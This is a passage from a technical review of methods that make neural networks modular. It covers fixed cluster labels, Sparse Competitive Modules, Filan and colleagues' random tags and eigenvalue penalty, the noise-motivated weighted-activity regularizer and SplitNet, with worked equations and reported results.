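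The effect of input labels may be smaller than this suggests. Bürgin and colleagues study layers in which fixed masks hide different inputs from different neurons. If the inputs are strongly correlated, a neuron can often recover a hidden pixel from the pixels it receives, and the neurons can still compute the same functions, though some need larger weights. Output classes have no such redundancy. Some methods, such as brain-inspired modular training, avoid choosing these labels by hand and instead learn to group input and output neurons by function.

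Even when all the neurons are hidden, clusters that span several layers require each neuron to keep its label from one matrix to the next. Suppose a hidden layer has four neurons, grouped as {1,2} and {3,4} when they are outputs of the first matrix but as {1,3} and {2,4} when they are inputs to the second. Each cluster of the first matrix then feeds both clusters of the second, so the two matrices could each reach $C = 1$ without dividing the network into two parts. Renaming the neurons can't fix this, because each neuron keeps both of its labels. Using the same consecutive blocks for every layer avoids the problem, whereas an algorithm that labels each matrix separately would need an extra matching step.

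The condition is stricter for transformers, because each layer adds its output to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through the whole network. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) shows that a renaming of the stream's coordinates must therefore be the same at every layer. According to *GradMetaNet* (2025), the hidden neurons inside each feed-forward block (the multilayer perceptron) can still be renamed separately. So for blind labels on a transformer trained from scratch, any choice is as good as another as long as each stream coordinate keeps one label throughout. Fitting labels to the weights is harder, since the grouping of coordinates that suits layer 2 may differ from the one that suits layer 9.

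There may be no good way to group the coordinates of the residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) matches two independently trained transformers by rotating the whole stream, not just reordering its coordinates. If features lie along directions that mix many coordinates, assigning each coordinate to one cluster would split most features between clusters, whichever clusters one chose.

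### Pretrained networks

Neurons in a trained network already have roles. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis*, measured how often each feed-forward neuron of the language model Llama-2-7B was among the most active for a word or word fragment. Most neurons were among the most active only about 7% of the time, but a small group almost always was. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertWeaver*, found a similar division in Qwen2.5-7B, where the specialised neurons formed groups that became active together on related tasks. Swapping two neurons from different groups, while leaving the cluster labels in place, would change what the clusters contain.

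The order in which a model stores its hidden neurons still carries no information about these roles, because pretraining started from random weights and treated the neurons alike. Using consecutive blocks of neurons as clusters in GPT-2 or Pythia is therefore equivalent to assigning neurons to clusters at random, and the symmetry argument does not justify a random assignment in fine-tuning.

Golechha and colleagues report that $C$ for Pythia-70m with four clusters was 0.24 before fine-tuning and 0.97 after two epochs with the penalty. They don't state which labels gave the first value, but it is just below chance, as expected for arbitrary clusters. About 76% of the squared weight lay between clusters at the start, and almost all of it had to shrink or be outweighed by growth inside the clusters. Labels that followed the existing structure might have left more of the original network intact.

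So Gemma's drop in performance shows how much separation hurts under random labels. The drop could be smaller under well-chosen labels, but how much smaller is unknown. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune one pretrained model with the same penalty under several random labelings and several labelings computed from its weights or activations, then compare performance at equal $C$. Several random labelings are needed because some will happen to suit the pretrained weights better than others.

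Existing methods can compute such labels. *MoEfication* (2021) converts a trained network into a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its groups of neurons for each input. To form the groups, it draws a graph in which two neurons are strongly linked if they are often active together, then divides the graph into groups with strong links inside. Pei and colleagues also convert networks this way, but put the always-active neurons in their own group. When their converted Llama-2-7B used three quarters of its feed-forward neurons, it scored 69.4% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. A conversion that grouped neurons by their weights scored 60.8%, and the original model scored 76.0%. The two conversions also differ in how they choose groups for each input, so the labels explain only part of the gap. Neither method penalises cross-cluster weights.

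### Clusters of unequal size

The symmetry argument compares labelings with the same cluster sizes, so it doesn't show whether four clusters of 16 neurons are better than clusters of 40, 8, 8 and 8. If a task has one large component and three small ones, equal clusters may split the large component. Zhao and colleagues found that the first and last layers of the models they studied consisted mostly of neurons active on every task, while the middle layers had many specialised ones. They therefore give the group of shared neurons a different size in each layer.

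Unequal cluster sizes also raise the chance level, here from 0.25 to 0.44, so the network with unequal clusters might score better just because the penalty applies to a smaller share of its weights.

### Sparse Competitive Modules: fixed blocks, learned use

Sparse Competitive Modules, the method from *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (August 2026), starts from the same equal-sized blocks of consecutive neurons but puts no penalty on the weights.

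For every input, the method computes each block's energy, the length of the vector formed by its neurons' activations. It keeps the block with the highest energy on and sets the others to zero, both in training and in use. A softmax also turns the energies into probabilities, and two extra loss terms act on these. One rewards a clear winner for each input, and the other rewards even use of the blocks across a batch, since otherwise one block could win every input, improve through the extra training and keep winning. Neither term uses the images' class labels. Because the blocks are in hidden layers of a network trained from scratch, the symmetry argument applies here too, and starting with blocks of consecutive neurons has no disadvantage.

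The main test used a convolutional network on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The network had three hidden fully connected layers of 512 neurons, the second of which had four blocks. The table compares this network with an ordinary one and one trained with the clusterability penalty. The last column gives the mutual information between an image's class and the block with the highest energy, which measures how much one reveals about the other. It is 0 if they are unrelated and at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ with four blocks.

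| Method | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Sparse Competitive Modules | 57.8% | 0.65 |

The row for the clusterability penalty is useful because it comes from a different group and a larger classifier. The penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point here. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the penalised network scored slightly higher than the ordinary one, but the difference was within the noise. These results hardly support the paper's statement that enforcing clusterability damages accuracy. None of its tables gives $C$, so it is unclear how far the penalty separated the blocks in these networks.

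The results of switching blocks off are more mixed than the mutual information results. The researchers assigned each class to the block that won most often on its images, then removed each block in turn and compared the loss of accuracy on its own classes with the loss on the others. In the second hidden layer, the difference was 11.0 points for Sparse Competitive Modules, 10.6 for the ordinary network and 21.9 for the clusterability penalty. But the penalised network's blocks had very unequal shares of the classes, despite having equal numbers of neurons. One block won most often for 69 of the 100 classes in the second layer, and one won for 86 in the third. The competitive method gave each block between 23 and 28 classes. These figures come from a single random seed.

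A variant, used for the results in the table, also lets block sizes change. It places the neurons on a ring and gives each block a soft, bell-shaped region whose width is learned. The total width is fixed, so one block can grow only if others shrink. With four blocks, this raised the mutual information from 0.41 to 0.64 and left accuracy about the same. This is some evidence that the equal-size constraint is worth relaxing, at least when the aim is specialisation.

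Because the weights are unconstrained, a block in one layer can send signals to every block in the next, and nothing in the loss makes $C$ rise. The separation comes from switching blocks off. If two neighbouring 512-neuron layers each have four equal blocks with one active, an input uses only a 128-by-128 part of the matrix between them, which is a sixteenth of the weights. A researcher can ignore the rest for that input, but another input may use a different sixteenth.

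## Random starting tags and a label-free eigenvalue penalty: Filan and colleagues

A penalty with fixed blocks needs its labels throughout training. Filan and colleagues (2021) tried two methods that depend on labels less. The first uses labels once, to rescale the starting weights, and then discards them. The second uses no labels and penalises a property of the whole weight graph. Both are early experiments on small image classifiers, and nobody has published a repeat of either on a language model. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan's 2024 doctoral thesis, presents both methods again with the same results.

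### Tags that last for one step

Filan and colleagues draw the starting weights as usual and give each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random. They multiply every weight between neurons with different tags by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, and every weight between neurons with the same tag by $1 + (1-\beta)(c-1)$. They then train the network normally, with no extra term in the loss.

For their fully connected networks they chose $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$, which multiplies same-tag weights by 4.6 and cross-tag weights by 0.6. Two random neurons share a tag with probability 0.1, so the average factor is $0.1 \times 4.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6 = 1$, and the mean size of a weight stays the same. When the factors are squared, same-tag weights contribute $0.1 \times 4.6^2 = 2.12$ and cross-tag weights $0.9 \times 0.6^2 = 0.32$, so about 87% of the squared weight starts inside tags, compared with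 10% by chance.

The total squared weight also grows by a factor of 2.44, so at the start of training the sums that a hidden layer receives are about 1.6 times as large as usual. This didn't hurt training on MNIST, where tagged and ordinary networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons both reached about 98% accuracy on new images, with five networks per condition.

Filan and colleagues measured separation by running spectral clustering with 12 clusters on the trained network and computing n-cut. Tagged networks averaged 8.72, compared with 10.02 for ordinary ones. They then pruned the networks, setting the smallest weights to zero in stages as training continued, until 90% were gone. After pruning, the averages were 5.75 for tagged networks and 8.88 for ordinary ones. Dividing n-cut by 12 gives the probability that a randomly drawn link leaves its cluster. The tags reduced this probability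 from 74% to 48% in the pruned networks, so nearly half the link weight still crossed between clusters. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the pruned n-cuts were 6.27 and 8.69, again with almost no change in accuracy.

Pruning probably helps the tagged networks so much because cross-tag weights start small. If the starting weights come from a uniform distribution, 87% of same-tag weights are larger than every cross-tag weight before training. With ten tags, same-tag weights make up a tenth of the weights between hidden layers, the same fraction that pruning keeps. If pruning had kept exactly those weights in each matrix, the hidden layers would have split into ten separate networks. The n-cut was 5.75, so this didn't happen, and training must have made many cross-tag weights large enough to survive pruning.

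The tags also don't cover about half of the network's weights, because pixels have no tags. The first weight matrix, which connects 784 pixels to 256 neurons, contains 200,704 of the 399,872 weights.

The method barely changed n-cut in convolutional networks. For a small one trained on MNIST, n-cut fell from 10.69 to 10.53 before pruning and from 10.46 to 10.15 after. For a VGG, a deeper convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, it rose slightly, from 8.19 to 8.21 before pruning and from 8.13 to 8.21 after. Filan and colleagues used $\beta = 0.8$ for these networks, which gives factors of 0.8 and 2.8 and puts only about 58% of the squared weight inside tags. Some of the difference may come from this weaker initial bias, but the published runs can't separate its effect from that of the architecture.

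### Whether the final clusters are the tags

In describing the experiment, Filan doesn't say whether the clusters found after training matched the tags. They can't have matched exactly, because there were ten tags and twelve clusters. At best, the algorithm would have split a couple of tags or put some pixels in clusters of their own.

Tagged and ordinary networks differed only in their starting weights, so the extra separation must come from the tags. This is indirect evidence that the tags survived in some form. But a neuron that started with tag 3 could have ended up among the neurons of tag 7, and n-cut would not reflect this, since the algorithm computes new clusters from the final weights. Computing n-cut and $C$ with the original tags as labels would have shown, with little computation, whether neurons kept their tags. So would matching each cluster to the tag it overlaps most and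 counting the hidden neurons whose tag matches their cluster's.

This makes the method hard to classify as fixed or learned. The tags are random and chosen in advance, like the blocks of Golechha and colleagues, and because hidden neurons are symmetric, any random choice with the same group sizes is again equally good. But the method doesn't require neurons to keep their tags once training starts.

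### Comparing a network with its own shuffled weights

Pruning alone lowers the n-cut, because a sparse random graph is easier to divide than a dense one, so a low n-cut doesn't always mean that training has organised the weights into groups. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each trained network with 50 copies in which they had randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix (or, for convolutional networks, the link strengths between channels). They clustered the copies with the same algorithm and counted how many had a lower n-cut than the original. If none did, the one-sided p-value is 1/51, just under 0.02.

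The test separates two effects that n-cut mixes together: how the sizes of the weights are distributed, and where the weights are. For the tagged networks on MNIST, the whole improvement came from position:

| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Tagged, before pruning | 8.72 | 10.07 |
| Ordinary, after pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 |
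| Tagged, after pruning | 5.75 | 9.20 |

The shuffled copies of the pruned tagged networks were no easier to divide than those of the pruned ordinary networks. All five tagged networks were also easier to divide than all 50 of their shuffled copies, both before and after pruning.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of the 2021 paper, includes a check on the test. The researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels and measured n-cut with four clusters. When there were too many images to memorise, pruning lowered the networks' n-cut to 2.09, but their shuffled copies averaged 2.08, so pruning had made them sparser without organising them. When there were few enough to memorise, the networks averaged 1.88 against 2.01 for their copies, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every copy. Memorising even random data seems to organise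 the weights in a way that training alone doesn't.

A trained network can also look less modular than its shuffled copies. Filan and colleagues trained some MNIST networks with an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and then pruned them. These networks had an n-cut of 10.06, compared with 2.72 for their shuffled copies. This is probably because a few large weights held most of the total strength. Shuffling scatters these weights at random, which leaves small groups of neurons almost cut off from the rest and so lowers n-cut. In the trained network, the large weights have to form connected paths from the pixels to the outputs. A network can therefore have a higher n-cut than its shuffled copies without being unusually tangled, and the n-cut of the copies may itself be misleading.

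### Why small eigenvalues mean a good partition

The second method needs a matrix built from the weight graph. Let $A$ be the table of link strengths, so that $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, or zero if there is no link. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of degrees $d_i$. The normalized Laplacian is

$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A) = I - D^{-1}A$$

If each neuron $i$ has a number $u_i$, multiplying by $L_{\text{norm}}$ replaces each $u_i$ with the difference between $u_i$ and the average of the numbers on the neurons linked to it, weighted by link strength. An eigenvector is a set of numbers that this operation only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, every neuron's number is close to the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.

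Putting the same number on every neuron gives an eigenvalue of 0, so the smallest eigenvalue carries no information. The second smallest is informative because the numbers in its eigenvector can't all be the same. They can differ while staying close to their neighbours' average only if the graph has weakly linked parts, with high numbers in one part and low numbers in the other. In the extreme case, *Spectral bounds of multi-way Cheeger constants via cyclomatic number* (2024) states that the $k$-th smallest eigenvalue is zero exactly when the graph has at least $k$ disconnected pieces. *FairAD* (2025), a paper on fair graph clustering, describes the standard step of reading a two-cluster partition from the signs of the second eigenvector's entries.

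The 4-by-4 matrix from the first section shows this at work. Its second eigenvalue is 0.195. Scaled so that input neuron 1 has the value 1, the eigenvector is

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input side | 1.00 | −0.72 | 0.33 | −0.47 |
| Output side | 0.66 | −0.69 | 1.24 | −0.52 |

Neurons 1 and 3 are positive on both sides and neurons 2 and 4 are negative, so the labels are {1,3} and {2,4}, the grouping that separated this matrix well.

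The sum of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues is also a lower bound on n-cut. The n-cut of any labeling is a sum of $k$ terms, one for each cluster, each computed from a vector with a 1 for every neuron in the cluster and a 0 for every other neuron. If the entries can be any real numbers, the smallest possible value of the sum is $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k$, so no labeling can have a lower n-cut. In the example, the bound is 0.195, and the best labels found above have an n-cut of 0.254.

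A low bound doesn't guarantee that a good partition exists, so a Cheeger inequality is needed. *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities* (2011) gives a version for more than two clusters. For $k$ separate groups of neurons, the smallest achievable share of link weight leaving the worst group is at least $\lambda_k/2$ and at most a constant times $k^2\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. Pushing $\lambda_k$ toward zero therefore forces the graph to have $k$ well-separated groups, but for moderate values of $\lambda_k$ the upper limit is too loose to guarantee them.

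### The penalty and its gradient

Filan and colleagues added the second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the loss, with a penalty strength of 0.1. Since $\lambda_1 = 0$, the sum of these three is the lower bound on n-cut for four clusters. They measured n-cut with twelve clusters, however, and that bound has eleven terms that can be above zero. The penalty acts on only three, so one would expect a limited drop in n-cut even if it worked perfectly.

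Gradient descent needs to know how an eigenvalue changes when a weight changes. Suppose the eigenvector is scaled so that $\sum_i d_i u_i^2 = 1$, and the eigenvalue isn't repeated. Then

$$\frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial |W_{ij}|} = (u_i - u_j)^2 - \lambda\,(u_i^2 + u_j^2)$$

If two neurons have very different numbers, the first term dominates, the gradient is positive, and training shrinks the weight between them. If they have similar numbers, the gradient is usually negative and the weight grows. In the example, the two weights of size 1 between the groups have gradients of 0.080 and 0.045, while the weight of 3 in the top left corner has a gradient of −0.011. (The derivation printed in Filan's thesis omits half of the effect that a weight has through the degrees of its two neurons. It's unclear whether the training code does the same.)

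The numbers $u_i$ serve as labels here, and they are computed from the current weights. Suppose that in the example the task loss lowers input neuron 3's link to output 1 from 2 to 1 and raises its link to output 4 from 1 to 2. The neuron's entry in the eigenvector, again scaled so that input neuron 1 has the value 1, then goes from 0.33 to −0.08, so the neuron changes sides. The penalty had pushed mainly against its link to output 4 and now pushes mainly against its link to output 1. Neurons can switch sides like this at any step, with no reassignment procedure and no record of the move. Those with entries close to zero are the most likely to switch.

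With three eigenvalues, the partition is harder to read because it depends on three eigenvectors together. Individual eigenvectors also become unstable when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, which happens as a network approaches a clean division into four parts and all three eigenvalues approach zero. This instability is less of a problem for training, because the gradient of the sum of the three eigenvalues stays well defined as long as the fifth eigenvalue is clearly larger than the fourth.

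A related penalty updates its partition on a schedule. Tam and Dunson (2023), in *Spectral Gap Regularization of Neural Networks*, which extends their conference paper of 2020, penalise the second eigenvalue of $D - A$, without the division by degrees. They compute the eigenvector $u$ exactly only once in a while, for example every 100 training steps. In between, they hold it fixed and penalise

$$\sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|\,(u_i - u_j)^2$$

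This is an L1 penalty in which each weight has its own coefficient, which is high for links between neurons on different sides and close to zero for links between neurons with similar numbers. Between updates it therefore works much like a penalty with fixed labels, but each update can change the labels. Tam and Dunson wanted networks that generalise better, and compared their method with standard methods for reducing overfitting.

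Leaving out the division by degrees is a drawback if the goal is separation. Halving every weight halves the second eigenvalue of $D - A$, which lowers the penalty without making the network any easier to divide. The eigenvalues of $L_{\text{norm}}$ don't change when all weights shrink by the same factor.

They can still change under the rescaling of individual ReLU neurons described earlier. Filan and colleagues noticed that this rescaling could lower the penalty without making the network more modular. After every gradient step, they therefore rescaled each hidden neuron so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length $\sqrt 2$, and adjusted its outgoing weights to compensate. This keeps the network's function the same but prevents rescaling from lowering the penalty. Golechha and colleagues describe no such step for their loss.

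### What the eigenvalue penalty achieved

Computing eigenvalues is expensive, so Filan and colleagues tested the penalty on a much smaller network than the tags. It had three hidden layers of 64 neurons and took MNIST images shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Its weight graph has 251 points, compared with 1,818 for the network in the tag experiment. The cost of a full eigenvalue calculation grows with the cube of the number of points, so it would be about 380 times higher for the larger network. They trained ten networks per condition:

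| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before pruning | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Penalised, before pruning | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Ordinary, after pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| Penalised, after pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

The penalty lowered n-cut in both cases. Filan describes the loss of accuracy as small, which is true before pruning. After pruning, the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

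Before pruning, the penalised networks had a higher n-cut than their own shuffled copies, so shuffling their weights at random made them, on average, easier to divide. Filan and colleagues' statement that the penalised networks are more clusterable relative to their copies therefore doesn't hold at that stage. The penalty seems to have changed the distribution of weight sizes, probably by making a few weights large and many small, and that alone lowers n-cut.

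After pruning, the n-cut fell by 1.60, from 7.11 to 5.51. The copies' n-cut fell by 1.12, so roughly 0.48 of the improvement came from where the weights are and the rest from how their sizes are distributed. The split is approximate because the two effects don't simply add up.

These experiments don't show that tags work better than the eigenvalue penalty. The tagged networks reached a similar n-cut with no loss of accuracy, and all of the improvement came from position, but the two experiments differ in network size, image size, training length and number of runs. Even the ordinary pruned networks had very different n-cuts, 8.88 in one experiment and 7.11 in the other, so 5.75 and 5.51 aren't directly comparable. Each method also has a setting that controls its strength, and the published results for fully connected networks cover only one value of each. A fair comparison would use both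 methods on the same network at several strengths and plot n-cut against accuracy. This should be feasible at the size of the tag experiment with iterative methods that compute only the few smallest eigenvalues.

Filan also reports that neither method made convolutional networks clusterable, and that these experiments don't show whether clusters found this way do different jobs. Filan and colleagues separately tested how the results depend on the number of clusters, using ordinary networks and values from 2 to 12.

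### Regularizers derived from noise

Unlike methods that use labels or eigenvalues, a more recent method does not describe groups of neurons and relies on the task to create them. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, started from the observation that the activity of biological neurons is noisy and that the noise grows with the activity. They added this kind of noise to the hidden neurons of a small network during training.

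The task had an obvious modular solution. The network received four numbers and had to output four numbers, each a different random nonlinear function of one input. It had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The noise on a neuron with activation $h$ had variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, where the noise is the same for every neuron, the network learned the task, but its connections were thoroughly mixed. With $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 2$, its neurons split into four groups, one for each function.

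To find out why, Qian and colleagues calculated how much the noise adds to the error. If neuron $j$ has noise of variance $\sigma^2 |h_j|^\alpha$ and sends it to output $i$ through the weight $W_{ij}$, the expected squared error grows by $\sigma^2 W_{ij}^2 |h_j|^\alpha$. Adding this up over all connections gives a penalty that one can use without any noise, the weighted-activity regularizer:

$$L_{WA} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{i,j} \left(W^{(\ell)}_{ij}\right)^2 \left|h^{(\ell)}_j\right|^\alpha$$

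Here $\ell$ runs over the layers. A weight is expensive if it is large and the neuron it comes from is very active.

This discourages the network from canceling out unwanted information. Suppose the first output should ignore the second input, but two neurons carry that input with an activation of 5 and connect to the first output with weights of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel exactly, so they don't affect the task loss. With $\alpha = 2$, however, the two connections add $25 + 25 = 50$ to the penalty, and the network can avoid all of it by removing them. The noise also discourages cancellation, because two independent errors don't cancel.

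With $\alpha = 0$ the penalty reduces to the sum of squared weights, which is much less useful here. Two neurons can carry $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, or $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt 2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt 2$ with the next layer undoing the mixture, and the sum of squared weights is the same either way. In a linear network, the same is true of $L_{WA}$ with $\alpha = 2$, since the squared activations also have the same total. Qian and colleagues found that a linear network trained with this kind of noise stayed mixed. The separation depends on the nonlinear function, and it was weaker with functions that level off for large inputs than with a variant of ReLU.

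Without noise in training, $L_{WA}$ also produced four groups. Penalising activations alone did too, but left some neurons permanently inactive. An L1 penalty gave sparse connections without clear groups. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also gave modular connections, because the noise it causes has a variance proportional to $h^2$. This may help explain why Filan and colleagues had earlier found an n-cut of 8.35 in pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout and 8.88 in those trained without it. The forerunner paper had called this finding surprising, since dropout should encourage neurons to spread their weight over many inputs.

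The groups followed the task even when the task was only partly modular. In one version, the network had to mix two of the four inputs before applying the functions. The first layer formed three groups, one of which did the mixing, and the later layers formed four. When the mixing came after the functions, the network kept four groups until the last layer. A fixed assignment with four clusters in every layer would have conflicted with the solution in the first layer of one version and the last layer of the other.

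Qian and colleagues counted groups by linking neurons in the same layer that receive input from the same sources, then looking for eigenvalues near zero. They report neither $C$ nor n-cut, so one can't compare their networks with those of Filan and colleagues on the same scale. They also used only synthetic tasks, most of which split cleanly into independent parts. $L_{WA}$ has no term that directly rewards separation, so it might produce few groups or none on a task like classifying photographs, where the parts share much of their processing.

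Plain sparsity may do more on other tasks than it did here. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) studies networks that learn several rules at once. A stronger sparsity penalty shrank the set of weights that each rule needed, while accuracy on that rule stayed close to the full network's. This result concerns which weights a rule depends on, and even a small set of weights can be closely connected to the rest of the graph.

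The main drawback of letting the groups emerge from training on the task is the amount of data it takes. Qian and colleagues varied the number of independent functions $D$ and found that the number of training examples needed before groups appeared grew exponentially with $D$. They attribute this to the network having to discover that each output depends on only one input. It can do so only where several examples lie close together, and the number of small regions to fill grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A network that had the right groups from the start would need roughly as much data as it takes to learn a single function. Fixed labels could supply those groups, but only if each input had the same label as the output that depends on it. Random labels would work for the hidden neurons, but labeling the inputs and outputs correctly would require knowing the structure of the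 task in advance.

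## Learned group membership: SplitNet and learned channel groups

SplitNet (Kim et al., 2017) learns during training which features and output classes belong together, so nobody has to assign them to groups in advance. It trains group membership probabilities for neurons and output classes along with the weights, then deletes the weights that join different groups. Kim and colleagues wanted networks with fewer weights that could run in parallel on several processors, rather than networks that are easier to study.

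Deleting the cross-group weights separates the groups completely, so the affected layers have $C = 1$ and an n-cut of zero whatever the assignment. Assignments therefore can't be compared by either measure, only by the network's accuracy for a given number of weights.

### The three terms of the penalty

A user of SplitNet chooses the number of groups $k$ and the layer where splitting starts. The layers below it are not split, because they detect features such as colours and stripes that every class can use. From that layer up, each weight matrix $W$ has soft group memberships $p_{iu}$ for its input neurons and $q_{ju}$ for its output neurons, as in the first section. The output neurons of the last matrix are the classes, so SplitNet also learns which classes should share a group.

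The probabilities come from unrestricted numbers $\alpha$ through the softmax function:

$$p_{iu} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{iu}}}{\sum_v e^{\alpha_{iv}}}$$

and likewise for $q$. Gradient descent can change $\alpha$ freely while the probabilities stay positive and add up to 1. The patent application by Hwang and colleagues, which covers the same method, also mentions optimising the probabilities directly under the constraint that they add up to 1. That version often converged faster, but softmax gave more meaningful groups.

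For every split layer, the loss gains a term $\gamma_1 R_W + \gamma_2 R_D + \gamma_3 R_E$, on top of the cross-entropy and the usual penalty on squared weights. The user sets the three strengths $\gamma$. The cross-group term $R_W$ has a part for the rows of $W$ and a part for its columns:

$$R_W = \sum_u \sum_i (1 - p_{iu}) \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j W_{ij}^2 q_{ju}^2} \;+\; \sum_u \sum_j (1 - q_{ju}) \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i W_{ij}^2 p_{iu}^2}$$

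If all memberships are 0 or 1, the row part puts each input neuron's weights into one vector for each group other than the neuron's own, then adds up the lengths of these vectors. The column part does the same for the weights arriving at each output neuron. For the 4-by-4 matrix in the first section, $R_W$ is 14.5 with the groups {1,2} and {3,4}, and 4 with the better groups {1,3} and {2,4}.

$R_W$ penalises the lengths of weight vectors, and the gradient of a vector's length has size 1 however short the vector is. $R_W$ therefore keeps pulling at full strength on a group of weights that is already close to zero, whereas the pull from $C$ in the clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues fades as weights shrink. This lets SplitNet bring cross-group weights so close to zero that deleting them should change little.

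The drawback is that shrinking all the weights together lowers $R_W$ without improving $C$. This matters in networks with batch normalization, which brings activations to a standard size and then multiplies them by a learned factor. Hwang and colleagues point out that the weights in such networks tend to shrink while the learned factor grows to compensate. They suggest either dividing $W$ by its overall length before computing $R_W$ or switching off the learned factor.

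The overlap term $R_D$ pushes memberships toward 0 or 1, and the balance term $R_E$ stops one group from absorbing everything:

$$R_D = \sum_{u<v} \Big( \sum_i p_{iu} p_{iv} + \sum_j q_{ju} q_{jv} \Big), \qquad R_E = \sum_u \Big( \big(\textstyle\sum_i p_{iu}\big)^2 + \big(\sum_j q_{ju}\big)^2 \Big)$$

Since one neuron's memberships add up to 1, its contribution to $R_D$ is $(1 - \sum_u p_{iu}^2)/2$, which is zero only if the neuron belongs entirely to one group. Here are the values for one side of a layer with 64 neurons and four groups:

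| Memberships | Overlap term | Balance term |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron spread evenly over the groups | 24 | 1,024 |
| Every neuron in the same group | 0 | 4,096 |
| 16 neurons entirely in each group | 0 | 1,024 |

Only the last arrangement minimises both. Hwang and colleagues report that if $\gamma_3$ is too low, all features and classes end up in a single group.

### How a membership moves toward a neuron's strongest group

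Take one input neuron $i$ and hold the weights and all other memberships still. In the row part of $R_W$, group $u$ contributes $(1 - p_{iu})\,a_{iu}$, where

$$a_{iu} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j W_{ij}^2 q_{ju}^2}$$

is the strength of the neuron's links into group $u$. Raising $p_{iu}$ lowers the penalty at the rate $a_{iu}$. But one probability can rise only if others fall, and the softmax function accounts for this. Its derivative $\partial p_{iv}/\partial \alpha_{iu}$ is $p_{iv}(\mathbb{1}[u = v] - p_{iu})$, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\alpha_{iu}$ by

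$$\eta\,\gamma_1\, p_{iu} \Big( a_{iu} - \sum_v p_{iv}\, a_{iv} \Big)$$

The sum is the neuron's average link strength across the groups, weighted by its current memberships. The neuron's membership therefore shifts toward groups it is linked to more strongly than this average and away from the others. With two groups, the change in $\alpha_{i1}$ is $\eta\gamma_1\, p_{i1} p_{i2} (a_{i1} - a_{i2})$.

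Input neuron 3 in the 4-by-4 matrix has a weight of 2 to output 1 and a weight of 1 to output 4. Suppose that its memberships in groups A and B are 0.5 each, that outputs 1 and 3 have memberships of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and that outputs 2 and 4 have the reverse. The neuron's link strength is then 1.26 into A and 1.00 into B. With $\eta\gamma_1 = 1$, the row part of $R_W$ raises the neuron's $\alpha$ for A by 0.066 and lowers its $\alpha$ for B by the same amount. The column part changes them in the same directions, because membership in A raises the penalty on the neuron's weight to output 4, while membership in B raises the penalty on its larger weight to output 1. If the other input neurons also have memberships of 0.5, the two parts together change each $\alpha$ by 0.106.

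The move then reinforces itself. As the neuron leans toward A, the penalty on its links into B increases, those links shrink, and the difference $a_{iA} - a_{iB}$ grows. The overlap term adds a push proportional to $p_{iu}(p_{iu} - \sum_v p_{iv}^2)$, which favours whichever group is ahead, regardless of the weights. A large $\gamma_2$ early in training would therefore turn small accidental leads into firm memberships. The balance term counteracts overfull groups, so it can move a neuron to a group that does not hold most of its weight.

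The factor $p_{i1}p_{i2}$ is 25 times smaller at memberships of 0.99 and 0.01 than at 0.5 and 0.5, so a neuron that is almost entirely in one group moves back only slowly, which affects whether learned memberships settle. Exactly even memberships get no push, as with the soft version of $C$, but $R_W$ still acts on the weights. With even memberships, it equals $1 - 1/k$ times the summed lengths of all rows and columns of $W$, so it shrinks whole neurons regardless of group. Hwang and colleagues warn that some neurons' weights can vanish before any groups form, which is one reason the memberships start near $1/k$ but not exactly there.

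### From soft memberships to separate branches

Kim and colleagues use each layer's output memberships as the next layer's input memberships, so that each neuron keeps the same label from one matrix to the next. The groups then form separate branches from the layer where splitting starts up to the classes. A branch can also divide into subgroups in the next layer, and the subgroups' memberships add up to the branch's own.

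Residual networks need another constraint because a shortcut adds the input of each block of two convolutional layers to the block's output. Hwang and colleagues therefore give the input channels of the first layer and the output channels of the second the same group memberships. Blocks joined by plain shortcuts then share one grouping of channels, much as all the layers of a transformer would need to share one grouping of the residual stream.

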